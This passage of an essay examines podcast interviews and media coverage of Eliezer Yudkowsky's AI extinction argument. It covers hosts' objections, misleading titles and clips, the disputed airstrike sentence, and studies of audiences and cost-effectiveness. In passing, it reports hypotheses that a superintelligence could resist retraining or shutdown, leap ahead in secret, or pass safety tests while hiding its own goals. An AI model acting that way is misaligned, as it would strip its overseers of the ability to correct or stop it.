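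Yudkowsky doesn't think today's chatbots are aligned in the sense that matters. He brought up a boy whom a chatbot had encouraged to kill himself, to point out that nobody had programmed it to do so. A viewer commented that the boy had died, and one LessWrong reader thought most people would have mentioned his death instead of using the case only as evidence for an abstract claim. The example supports the claim that developers don't fully control what their systems do, but it does less to answer Klein, who had said that the systems *mostly* work and that developers could gradually correct the failures.

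Yudkowsky could have given a better answer to Klein's objection, and a listener who admires him later listed parts of it. Gradual correction works only while people can still correct the system, and a superintelligence might not let anyone retrain it or switch it off. The feedback that works on a chatbot could therefore stop working when people most need it. The listener said Klein and Yudkowsky didn't really get into this. He thought Klein's objection was reasonable and the interview was hardly a decisive case for a high p(doom).

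Klein had therefore come close to the crux that Kokotajlo and Erdil found on Patel's show, which was how much we can infer about later systems from the good behaviour of present ones. But he and Yudkowsky didn't say what evidence would settle it. Klein might have asked what a chatbot would have to do, or keep doing, to make Yudkowsky less worried. If Yudkowsky had answered that no behaviour by a weak system would count, listeners could at least have seen that they had to judge that claim.

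Many listeners had trouble following Yudkowsky's answers on Klein's show. One LessWrong reader spent most of the episode "tearing my hair out in frustration" because Yudkowsky kept replying with analogies that had no obvious connection to the questions. A friend who likes the show had said, unprompted, that he was lost. Some of the most popular comments under the video made similar complaints. Another reader guessed that the comparison between evolution and AI training was part of the trouble. He said it persuades people who think about evolution all the time, but most people learned about evolution once and rarely use it.

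Others liked the interview much more. One person who had heard only part of it was impressed and thought Yudkowsky had benefited from media training. Another recommended it as close to ideal for an audience outside Yudkowsky's usual circle. These commenters chose to post, and many already knew the argument, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the typical Klein listener responded. The commenters agree fairly well about where the conversation went wrong. Even someone who thought Yudkowsky had done better than in similar appearances said the conversation became pretty bad about halfway through, when Klein made his case about current systems.

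One commenter blamed the interview's short length. Yudkowsky had impressed him in other interviews, but those had always been longer, which gave Yudkowsky time to learn how the host pictured the problem and build an analogy to suit him. The commenter also liked it when Yudkowsky asked hosts to play the rogue AI, because you could hear them thinking. He thought this worked better than the book's story about a rogue AI called Sable, which many readers considered one of its weaker parts.

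The interview with Patel fits this explanation, but Patel had also prepared better questions, so it is hard to tell how much the extra hours helped. Fridman also had plenty of time, but the exchange about the box went badly. More time helps if the host uses it to follow up an answer. Yudkowsky can also do well with a host who simply keeps him on the subject. In foyle's shortform, a LessWrong user said Yudkowsky's conversation with Chris Williamson, the host of *Modern Wisdom*, was the best he had ever seen Yudkowsky explain the dangers. The user credited sharper analogies and Williamson's skill at avoiding diversions.

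### Hanson answers on another day

Robin Hanson, a specialist, appeared on Bankless in April 2023 and made the objections that Adams and Hoffman couldn't. He mainly doubted that one AI could quickly pull so far ahead of everything else that nobody could stop it. Hanson thinks innovation usually comes from many small improvements spread across many organisations. If that remains true, an AI that finds a way to improve itself should have rivals nearly as capable, and its owners should have time to notice what it is doing. The scenario in which everyone falls over dead in the same second requires one system to make a huge leap and keep the results secret.

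Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this years earlier, and listeners to Patel's show had heard Yudkowsky's version of the dispute. Yudkowsky said he had expected AI systems that each do many things, while Hanson had expected many specialized systems. He thought he had been right, but said he disliked claiming it because he had been wrong about so much. General-purpose chatbots support his side, but several companies now sell general-purpose systems of fairly similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson would expect. A host with both men present could have asked whether the danger depends on the systems being general or on one being far ahead.

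Bankless interviewed Yudkowsky and Hanson separately, so its listeners never heard them respond to each other directly. Yudkowsky made his case in February, and Hanson replied two months later, when Yudkowsky wasn't there to correct or answer him. The separate episodes let each man explain his view without sharing the time. But a listener had to remember the details of Yudkowsky's episode to check whether Hanson was answering what he had said, and neither host knew the subject well enough to point out a mismatch.

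When experts don't meet, people may fall back on deciding which of them to trust. Hanania admits in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that his habit of trusting arrogant doomers who seem smart had come into conflict with his habit of trusting Hanson. He tried to get Hanson and Yudkowsky to discuss it on his podcast, but could get only Hanson, who put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1 percent. That figure leaves out slower ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, so it isn't Hanson's whole p(doom), which is easy to miss when comparing it with Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

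A host who brings opponents together changes which objections they have to answer. The writer Coleman Hughes hosted Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson together on his podcast. Aaronson recalls in *Will AI Destroy Us?* that he sometimes sided with Marcus against Yudkowsky and sometimes with Yudkowsky against Marcus. Each man therefore heard objections from someone who agreed with him about something else. But all three accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong for humanity, so nobody was there to argue that the subject is a distraction from present harms.

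Yudkowsky told Patel he would not turn down a debate with Ilya Sutskever, who had helped found OpenAI and had anticipated much more of deep learning's success than Yudkowsky had. He hadn't sought out the heads of the laboratories, because he thought they wouldn't like him and that annoying them could make things worse. Hosts can try to bring the two sides together by inviting both at once, though Hanania's experience shows that they don't always get both.

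### Debates with a believer in the chair

On *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira has heard most of the common objections before his guests make them. This solves the problem that Adams and Hoffman had, but he mostly challenges people who think the danger is low or manageable, rather than those who argue that it is high. Ben Goertzel admitted to him that he couldn't quite argue for a compassionate superintelligence. The admission exposed a gap in Goertzel's case for optimism, but it doesn't establish Shapira's case for worry.

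The show comes closer to identifying what the disagreement depends on when a guest says what would change his estimate of the risk, as Emad Mostaque did with his test of whether a hacker could trick a new model. People could run that test, but an AI could pass it and still have goals of its own.

Few guests are likely to reverse their position during an episode. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build general AI, and Craig Kaplan came on the show to promote a plan, so both would have to give up a great deal in front of an audience. A debate can still help listeners if it reveals that a plan depends on something its author hasn't shown, as Kaplan's does.

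Shapira's own arguments also need questioning, and Robert Wright, a writer on evolution and religion, questioned them in NonZero Newsletter's *Rationalism and AI Doomerism*. According to the chapter list, Wright first asked how Shapira had become a follower of Yudkowsky. They then spent nearly seven minutes on whether intelligence leads to a desire for power and almost twelve on the comparison with evolution. Fridman's chapter on evolution was about half as long. Wright chose a premise that much of the argument depends on and gave it time. This is easier when the guest is an advocate who can explain the argument and the host isn't trying to win.

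### Should a host referee at all?

There is a good case that a host should draw the guest out and let the audience decide. Most hosts can't judge a dispute about how neural networks learn, and a weak objection can do more harm than silence. When Yudkowsky rebuts an objection that Roberts has just improvised, the audience may think he has answered the best one. The listener who disliked the EconTalk interview had something like this in mind when he said Yudkowsky should have used Roberts as a sounding board.

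But listeners usually know even less than the host. They can't ask the guest anything, and if he skips a premise, they may not notice. If the host only invites him to continue, the guest alone decides what needs defending. Klein was right to ask about current systems, even though the answers were confusing, because many listeners must have been wondering the same thing.

Drawing someone out and testing what he says are also more similar than they sound. Patel got his most revealing answer by asking why Yudkowsky gave less than a 1 percent chance to a plan he had made sound plausible. Patel had noticed that the description and the number didn't match, and he asked again when the first answer didn't explain why. He didn't need a rival theory of intelligence or special knowledge of machine learning to do this.

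## What happens when an interview is titled, clipped and shared?

Many more people see the title of a three-hour interview than hear its last hour. The host or a producer usually writes the title and description, picks the thumbnail (the still image people see before clicking) and chooses the clip that plays before the introduction. The show may also make short vertical clips for phones. Substack, which hosts *Doom Debates*, offers Shapira tools for making clips once an episode has a transcript. Anyone else can then post an excerpt with their own caption, and the guest normally has little say in any of this.

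One creator of YouTube videos about AI safety estimates that a thousand views of a long video earn roughly $3 to $10 from advertisements, and that short videos earn 10 to 100 times less per view. Clips therefore earn a show little money unless they bring people to the full episode. YouTube's recommendations also depend on whether people click on a video and how long they keep watching. An alarming title and a gripping first minute help with both, even if they misrepresent the conversation.

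The title "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" fairly states what Yudkowsky expects, but it leaves out his condition that somebody first builds a superintelligence with something like present methods. When Hanson came on two months later, the hosts called his episode "Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die", although Hoffman himself summarized Hanson's view as being that disaster was possible but not probable. Someone who saw only the titles would think the two guests were certain of opposite outcomes.

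Adams had advised listeners to skip the Yudkowsky episode if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. In the written description of Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die*, the warning became "Once you dive in, there's no going back", which probably tempted more people than it put off. The description also linked to the episode's digital collectible and promoted MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. Patel packaged his interview with Yudkowsky more soberly. His title also began with extinction ("Why AI Will Kill Us"), but then listed the other topics, and the description showed where to find his own objections.

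Cold opens can rearrange a conversation as well as shorten it. In 2026 Shapira interviewed Sophie and Jess, two laid-off Hollywood producers who host the podcast *Artificial Insanity*. His cold open joins ten remarks from across the episode, out of order, in just over a minute. Sophie predicts that AI will kill people without wiping us out, Jess says "We're scared", and Sophie talks about breaking up with an AI boyfriend. It works like a film trailer, and few viewers would mistake it for a continuous exchange, but they are more likely to misunderstand an excerpt that sounds complete.

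### Two excerpts from Bankless

The Bankless episode opens with Yudkowsky saying that "the last winds" are starting to blow and the fabric of reality is beginning to fray. He adds that this thing alone can't end the world, but that some of the vast sums going into it will probably accomplish something. The music and the hosts' introduction follow.

In the full interview, this was the end of his answer to Hoffman's question about whether ChatGPT was a fad. He first said he hoped that nobody would fix the technology's unreliability and that a ten-year "AI winter", a period of stalled progress and scarce funding, would follow. He then said, "This is not what I actually predict," before mentioning the winds.

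The cold open doesn't misstate Yudkowsky's prediction, since he had said himself that he didn't expect what he hoped for. It also keeps his reassuring sentence about "this thing alone", which a less scrupulous editor would have removed. But the listener can't tell what "this thing" is, and doesn't hear that Yudkowsky wants to be wrong or that he has a specific technical reason for thinking he might be. Without that context, his talk about the fabric of reality makes him sound like a prophet. Adding the sentence about the AI winter, which takes a few seconds, would have made him sound like someone who would be delighted if nothing happened.

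The collectible's artwork is based on 19 seconds of the interview, from 59:32 to 59:51. In that passage, Yudkowsky says that nobody knows how to make a good AI, that the first powerful AI is evil, and that it kills everybody before anybody can make it good. The sales page, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die* (2023), offers 100 copies.

He had actually said "the first *very* powerful AI", meaning a system far beyond ChatGPT, whose danger he had put at zero. ChatGPT was already powerful by most people's standards, so without "very", his claim looks as though events have already refuted it.

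The word "evil" is accurate but misleading. Yudkowsky borrowed it from Adams's question, which the excerpt leaves out, so a buyer can't tell that he expects an AI to be indifferent to us. The word also invites the objection that a machine has no reason to hate us, though Yudkowsky agrees with this and thinks the machine would kill us anyway.

Bankless introduced the passage with the words "According to Eliezer, we're already too late. Humanity is doomed." Yudkowsky did say on the show that it had become clear we were all going to die. But when Hoffman asked whether all hope was lost, he answered that he would keep fighting, which he wouldn't do if he had "literally zero hope". Only a hundred people could buy the collectible, so it can't have misled many. Still, out of an hour and a half of conversation, the hosts chose to sell one of the few passages in which Yudkowsky sounds as if he believes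 robots will be evil.

### The airstrike sentence

Yudkowsky's most disputed sentence comes from his *TIME* article, but he and his defenders have had to discuss it in interviews ever since. Patel spent the first nine minutes of their conversation on the article, and Shapira devoted two episodes to it in April 2026. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, proposed roughly the following:

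1. All countries stop large new training runs indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armies.
2. They shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold.
3. If a country outside the agreement is building a cluster, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
4. Diplomats make it clear that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear countries will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop the training runs.

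The proposal is alarming even without exaggeration, because governments would have to be ready to attack a country that had never agreed to the ban, and might then face its nuclear weapons. But states would use force only under an agreement, and only after someone had started building what they had banned.

Journalists usually quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes accurately but framed it misleadingly. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* quotes both that sentence and the passage on nuclear risk in full. It places them below a picture of the fireball from the first nuclear test and a second paragraph in which Yudkowsky wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that won't stop their research. The headline is closer to what he wrote than it looks, because he did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. But the claim about nuking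 countries is false. He had asked governments to accept the risk that somebody else would use nuclear weapons.

VICE's writer also made a serious objection, arguing that China and the United States would each respond to an airstrike on its own soil with the full force of its military, so the proposal could easily start the war that Yudkowsky described only as a risk. This objection is as strong against what Yudkowsky wrote as against the exaggerated version. It came after the exaggeration in the article, so readers who stopped after two paragraphs missed it.

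Futurism also quoted the sentence correctly, but the web address of its report contains the words "bomb datacenters". Shapira, in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, recalls the investor Marc Andreessen seizing on the word "airstrikes" on social media and declaring that people worried about extinction had become a violent movement. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, complains that opponents credit him with calls for "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters", neither of which he wrote. He says that when he objects, they tell him the difference is unimportant.

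An airstrike on a building is a bombing, but the shorter phrase omits the ban, the breach and the governments, so it could equally describe one man's truck bombing. "Nuking" also changes the weapon. Yudkowsky insists that his sentence was clear even out of context, provided people quoted it accurately. He overstates its clarity, because nearly all the context depends on the word "rogue", and a reader who hasn't seen the previous lines doesn't know what rule the datacentre has broken.

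He had also been less careful when speaking. In the article, the nuclear weapons belonged to the other side, but on Bankless a month earlier he had asked how the United States and China could ever come to sign a treaty under which "they would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if it built too large a GPU cluster. The question was rhetorical and meant to show how unlikely success was, but anyone who remembered it could honestly believe that he had spoken of nuclear strikes.

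### The correction and its own inaccuracy

Yudkowsky answered the first wave of criticism on Twitter, in posts that a LessWrong member collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He said every law ultimately rests on force, and that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to admit this openly. He argued that people who call for a treaty without mentioning how governments would enforce it are hiding the force it would require. He distinguished lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid, from unlawful force, which is what most people mean by "violence". He also said he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

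He said he had been so blunt because wars begin when countries misjudge what others will fight over. If the allies would really destroy a Russian GPU cluster, he argued, Russia should know this before building one. The LessWrong member who collected the posts found them useful but disagreed that the intended meaning had been obvious, since some of the forum's readers seemed to have misread the article on their own.

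Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that most agreements, including those against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them, and that striking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* replied that the attack was illegal and that no treaty had authorised it. The commenter knew of no treaty that allows force against a country that hasn't signed it, unless that country attacks first, and thought that arguing about the word "violence" missed this.

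Some of Yudkowsky's defenders leave the concession out. According to a criminal complaint reported in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, then threatened to kill everyone at the company's headquarters. People online blamed Yudkowsky's article, and Shapira invited critics onto his show to argue about it. He strongly condemned the attack.

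In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira debated John Alioto, an AI engineer who considers Yudkowsky's article violent rhetoric but doesn't blame him for other people's crimes. Shapira described a policy of using force against anyone who violates an "international democratically voted on treaty". Alioto objected that this was not Yudkowsky's position. He was right, at least about countries that never sign, because Yudkowsky had written about "a country outside the agreement", and a country can't break a treaty it hasn't joined. Yudkowsky also hadn't mentioned a democratic vote. The critics had left the treaty out of the proposal, while Shapira's description made the proposal sound more ordinary than it was.

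Shapira used this exchange as the cold open, which was a good choice because it shows exactly what the two men disagreed about. The cold open of his other episode, with Steven Balik, an investor who bets against companies he criticises in public, was much less informative. It begins with Balik calling Yudkowsky an esoteric terrorist and saying that "he's calling for bombing stuff". According to the chapter list, the two didn't debate the actual quotation until 25 minutes in, and they later found some common ground before arguing about terrorism. Shapira was trying to correct the misquotation, but he opened the episode with Balik repeating it, along with his own protest. A heated exchange holds an audience better than agreement does, and hosts who believe the extinction argument need an audience as much as other hosts do.

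### Do excerpts change what people understand?

No published experiment seems to have compared people who saw a clip about AI and extinction with people who saw the whole interview. The nearest evidence comes from a 2014 study of headlines, in which the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and his colleagues gave people news articles with headlines that either matched the main point or stressed a minor one. The misleading headlines affected what readers remembered and inferred, even though they had the full article. The researchers thought that a headline pushes people towards one interpretation, which they then struggle to revise.

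If the same is true of interviews, the title "We're All Gonna Die" could colour how someone hears everything that follows. But a three-hour conversation gives people who keep listening many more chances to revise a first impression than a short article does.

The airstrike dispute includes a few informal cases of people rereading the source and correcting themselves. One LessWrong user wrote that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes on AI centres, then reread the article and withdrew the claim, saying he had misremembered it. An Effective Altruism Forum user at first thought the article could only mean a threat to bomb nuclear-armed countries. After rereading it, this person decided that Yudkowsky probably meant conventional attacks on datacentres, but kept the main objection, that this was nuclear brinkmanship. Both people already cared about the subject and could open the text with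 one click. Someone who half remembers a clip from a three-hour video is less likely to go and find the passage.

### The case for clips

Clips can reach people who will never sit through an interview. Sophie and Jess have nearly 30,000 followers across their accounts, but according to the notes to their episode with Shapira, a clip got a million views and a reel got two million. The reel has about 67 views for every follower, so the great majority of its viewers must have come across it without following the show.

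The clip was about ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins, and the reel was about a film festival that defended a director after a protest over AI. Neither was about extinction. The show chose to mention these successes, so they aren't evidence of how a typical clip does. But they suggest that a strange or funny story about AI can spread widely without any mention of superintelligence. Sophie and Jess later discussed extinction with Shapira for much of a nearly two-hour episode, so viewers who went on from the goblin clip to the podcast could eventually hear the argument.

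People who make or fund videos about AI safety disagree about how much such reach is worth. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, because a good speaker puts the most important things first. Another would prefer the hour if even 5 or 6 million people watched it. Both were guessing, but the first view is most plausible for people who have never heard of the danger. Two minutes is enough for them to learn that serious researchers think AI could kill everyone, though not why they think so or what the best objections are.

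The creator who estimated the advertising rates decided against short videos for another reason. He said that people who make only short videos have very little power to get their audience to buy something or join an online group, let alone a protest, and that they struggle to move into longer videos, whereas people who make long videos can easily cut short ones from them. As evidence for long videos, he pointed to the many people working on AI safety who first came to the subject through Rob Miles, who explains it on YouTube. Advertisers seem to agree with him, since they pay much less for short views, but they are measuring sales, and persuading someone to buy a product is not much like persuading them that a treaty is worth the risk of war.

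A clip is more useful when it contains a whole exchange. Patel kept asking why Yudkowsky gave a plausible plan less than a 1 percent chance, and the question and answer would fit into a few minutes. So would Yudkowsky's full reply to Hoffman about ChatGPT, including the hope for an AI winter. Including the question also shows where the guest's words came from, which would have been enough to explain "evil" on the collectible. Such clips are longer and less startling than a single sentence about the end of the world, so they may get fewer views.

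## Who watches, and does it change their minds?

On YouTube, Yudkowsky's Bankless interview had at least 294,537 views by September 2025, according to a copy of the Bankless Podcast (2023) page. His conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast had about 1.8 million by June 2026. Geoffrey Hinton's interview on The Diary Of A CEO (2025) had 9.21 million within about two months. More people probably watched Hinton's interview because he has a Nobel Prize and the channel had 12 million subscribers, not because the episode's description puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent, far below Yudkowsky's estimate.

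YouTube's view counts don't show how many people watched an interview. Someone who watches Fridman's interview over several evenings can add several views, and someone who leaves after a minute or two can add one. The counts also leave out people who listen in a podcast app, who may even be the larger group. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2025) reports that Nathan Labenz, who hosts the interview show *Cognitive Revolution*, thinks he gets more engagement from audio than from video. Abramovitch and Chen wanted to estimate how much good a dollar does at different YouTube channels about AI safety, as GiveWell does for global health charities.

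Some shows also pay YouTube to promote their episodes. Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the AI safety podcast *The Inside View*, suggested in a comment on the estimate that a low ratio of likes to views can reveal this. He thought 50 likes on a podcast with 20,000 views, or 0.25 percent, was 20 to 40 times too low for a video people had found for themselves. Hinton's interview had about nine times that ratio, though a test designed for small channels may not suit a video with millions of viewers.

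### The price of attention

Abramovitch and Chen published their estimate in September 2025. They measured a channel's output in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

Views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

They then divided the result by the channel's costs. The three Qs are weights that the evaluator has to choose:

- Qa is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, or at a turning point in a career, counts for more.
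- Qf is how well the video gets its message across, compared with an average video by Rob Miles. If you would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its Qf is 0.25.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to -1 for the exact opposite.

The formula multiplies the weights, so disagreements about them compound. If two people differ by a factor of two on each weight, their totals can differ by a factor of eight. Someone who thinks a worldwide shutdown of AI would be a disaster could give Yudkowsky's interviews a negative Qm, and every extra viewer would then lower the score.

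Abramovitch based the audience weights partly on an informal survey. He asked about 50 people, nearly all of them at a venue and a regular social event in San Francisco, to name people who make videos about AI safety. Everyone thought of Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. Abramovitch gave a weight of 12 to Miles's audience and 4 to the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers. He admitted that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety.

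Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would yield only 10 minutes per dollar. The best results came from two channels that earn money, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips did worse.

But *Cognitive Revolution* is itself a podcast of long interviews. It did well largely because Abramovitch subtracted about $500,000 of income from its costs of about $750,000, so his finding applies mainly to podcasts funded by donations. He also later called the advantage of medium-length videos "a very weak claim" because he had so few channels to compare.

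### How much of an interview do people watch?

When creators didn't send their own figures, Abramovitch usually assumed that people watch 33 percent of a video. Trazzi thought this was too high for podcasts, since his own most-viewed ones averaged 12 percent. The choice of percentage makes a large difference to the estimated watch time of a long interview.

The Lex Fridman Podcast episode with Yudkowsky lasts about 198 minutes and has 1.8 million views. If every view had lasted to the end, people would have watched 356 million minutes. If the average view covered 33 percent of the episode, the total would be about 118 million minutes, or 65 minutes per view. At 12 percent, it would be about 43 million, or 24 minutes per view.

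The chapter on how AI may kill us begins about an hour and a half in. Someone who started at the beginning and watched for either of those averages would stop before reaching it. The Bankless video runs more than an hour and 43 minutes, and the first ten minutes are introduction. A viewer who watched 12 percent of it, about 12 and a half minutes, would hear Yudkowsky say that ChatGPT itself was no cause for worry. One who watched 33 percent would also hear him tell Adams that everyone would be dead, a few minutes before stopping.

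Viewing times vary around the average, with many people leaving in the first few minutes and others staying to the end. The number who heard Yudkowsky's whole argument is probably much smaller than the number of views, and those who left early heard mostly the cold open and the hosts' warnings.

The estimate leaves out Bankless and Fridman. Chen wanted to include Dwarkesh Patel, whose fans include heads of state, but Abramovitch thought too few of Patel's episodes were about AI safety.

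A guest's costs are also very different from a host's. Suppose that Yudkowsky's appearance on Fridman's show cost $10,000 in time and travel. Even at the 12 percent share, it would have produced about 4,300 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting. The product of the three weights would have to be below 0.07 to bring this down to the 300 of a good channel. Appearing on a long podcast may therefore be an excellent use of a guest's time even if such podcasts are a poor choice for a donor to fund.

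### Corrections from the creators

Trazzi also found that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel. Three videos about killer robots and nuclear war accounted for about 12 million of those views, and the podcast had closer to one million. He said the estimated viewing time for his own TikTok clips was about ten times too low, and that a dollar had bought 160 viewer-minutes rather than 18.

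Abramovitch replied that he had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes and received only view counts. He agreed that the institute's numbers were very uncertain. He was less worried about paid promotion, because the cost of advertising already lowers a show's score. Trazzi answered that the cost doesn't correct for promotion if the evaluator assumes that people who arrive through an advertisement watch a third of an episode.

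Miles made the largest correction. He said he had received about $300,000 in funding, not the $1 million in the estimate. He also counted at least 121 million minutes of viewing, including his videos on the popular channel Computerphile, compared with Abramovitch's count of about 32 million. Miles concluded that the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid work, which would account for some of the gap. But if the estimate for the best-known channel can be wrong by anything like that much, it is little help in judging smaller differences between an interview show and an explainer.

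The ranking also depends on what you count. Another commenter calculated views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first, with 217, and Shapira's *Doom Debates* came last, with one. Shapira said that most of his show's expected value lies in the chance that it will grow into a major influence on the debate. That is a fair point, but any young show could make it, and Abramovitch chose to count only what channels had already achieved.

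Several readers objected that viewing time doesn't measure impact. One compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out when its aim is to prevent malaria. Another wanted Abramovitch to track whether viewers understood a video, changed their minds and acted. Abramovitch agreed that he was ultimately trying to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to governments, but he used viewing time because he could measure it.

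Trazzi gave an example of the difference. A video by a small channel, Siliconversations, kept urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got fewer emails from its collaboration with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, according to people Trazzi had spoken to there.

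Measured by a count of emails, the Bankless interview would score close to zero however long people watched, because Yudkowsky's only advice to the audience was not to make things worse. But that count would miss anyone who heard the interview and later went to work on alignment.

### Interviews and scripted explainers

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, had long wanted a good short account of why AI could destroy humanity, but kept putting off writing one. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommends a podcast episode based on her case, made by Ben Bradford, a journalist at the American radio network NPR. The episode is part of a series on ways the world might end, and in it someone from the Future of Life Institute discusses what people should do about AI.

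If people watch an average of 12 percent of Fridman's interview, they hear 24 minutes, which would cover more than 60 percent of Bradford's episode. A scriptwriter can also put the essential steps of the argument in those minutes, whereas Fridman and Yudkowsky spent nearly all of their first 24 on GPT-4. Grace is well placed to say whether Bradford's episode represents her argument correctly, though she is not a neutral judge of it. Yudkowsky could not have been confident before his interview that it would represent his argument correctly.

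Scripted videos can be expensive. The careers charity 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000, including staff time, on one video for its channel AI in Context. Rational Animations has spent about $4.4 million in total. But Suzy Shepherd's *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama about superintelligence, had 507,000 views, more than the Bankless interview, and won a $20,000 prize. A commenter on Abramovitch's estimate calculated that each dollar bought 228 viewer-minutes, assuming viewers watched a third of the film and the prize covered its costs.

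Audience size depends heavily on who publishes the video. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million, about as many as Yudkowsky's interview with Fridman. Interview guests also reach someone else's audience, usually without paying for it.

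*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that films and documentaries can mobilise the public, and mentions the scripted films *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about the climate. But campaigners can't use a list of famous successes to estimate how likely the next film is to work, because it leaves out the films that nobody remembers.

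A script also removes the host's chance to object. Bradford could include objections, but he could choose ones he had good answers to, and nobody could press him for a better answer the way Patel pressed Yudkowsky. Bradford's 39 scripted minutes are probably better for a newcomer who wants to understand the argument, but someone who already understands it and wants to find its weaknesses would learn more from Patel's interview.

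### What happens to people's opinions?

The closest thing to a test of a long-form interview took place in front of an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk and then spoke for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before they took questions for 13 minutes. Kestin had collected objections in advance, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data.

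Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

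The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their answers most, by 12 points on average, and none lowered theirs. Their confidence also rose most, though confidence increased overall. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

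It makes sense that newcomers moved most, because they were hearing reasons the others already knew. But newcomers are the least able to tell a good reason from a bad one, so their growing confidence doesn't show that they judged the argument well.

There was no control group, and people gave their second answer just after listening to Soares, who plainly hoped for a higher number and co-wrote the paper with Kestin. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree. They didn't ask anyone again weeks later. The audience was unusually worried before the talk began, and a more sceptical one might have changed its answers more, or not at all.

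Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, under the label "Doomsday". Participants became more negative about whether AI is good for society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and lost some confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change, so it measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size.

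The questions about losing control of AI matter most here, including one on whether people might be unable to switch off a sufficiently advanced system. The results on these questions were inconclusive. Readers came to think worse of AI without clearly accepting one of the main steps in the extinction argument. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which made a change harder to measure, and 97 people is a small sample.

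The main experiment, with 718 other participants, tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think" and "make decisions", changes readers' opinions. It made little or no difference to most opinions. This gives little support to critics who worry that Yudkowsky makes AI sound like a person when he says that it wants or hides something, though the texts in the experiment were neutral explainers and participants saw them only once.

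Other studies report bigger effects from weaker measurements. In a pilot experiment, Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, showed people educational material for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson asked people whether they had changed their minds, which invites them to say yes and is less reliable than comparing their answers from before and after.

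The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such dangers, has surveyed people before and after they saw articles and videos. Its founder wrote in a comment on Abramovitch's estimate that 22 percent had changed their minds about AI as an existential risk and that the change had lasted. He applied this rate to the audiences of articles in *TIME* and other outlets and concluded that the group had converted about 1.8 million people. But he estimated those audiences mostly from circulation figures, which he said might be too high. Unlike survey participants, who have agreed to read an article, many people who buy a magazine never open it.

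Specialists have specific objections. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on what they found implausible in a text about AI safety. One disliked its projections of enormous improvements within a few years, and compared them to the claim that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. Even a moving interview would give this expert no reason to change his mind if it never discussed the pace of progress.

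### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

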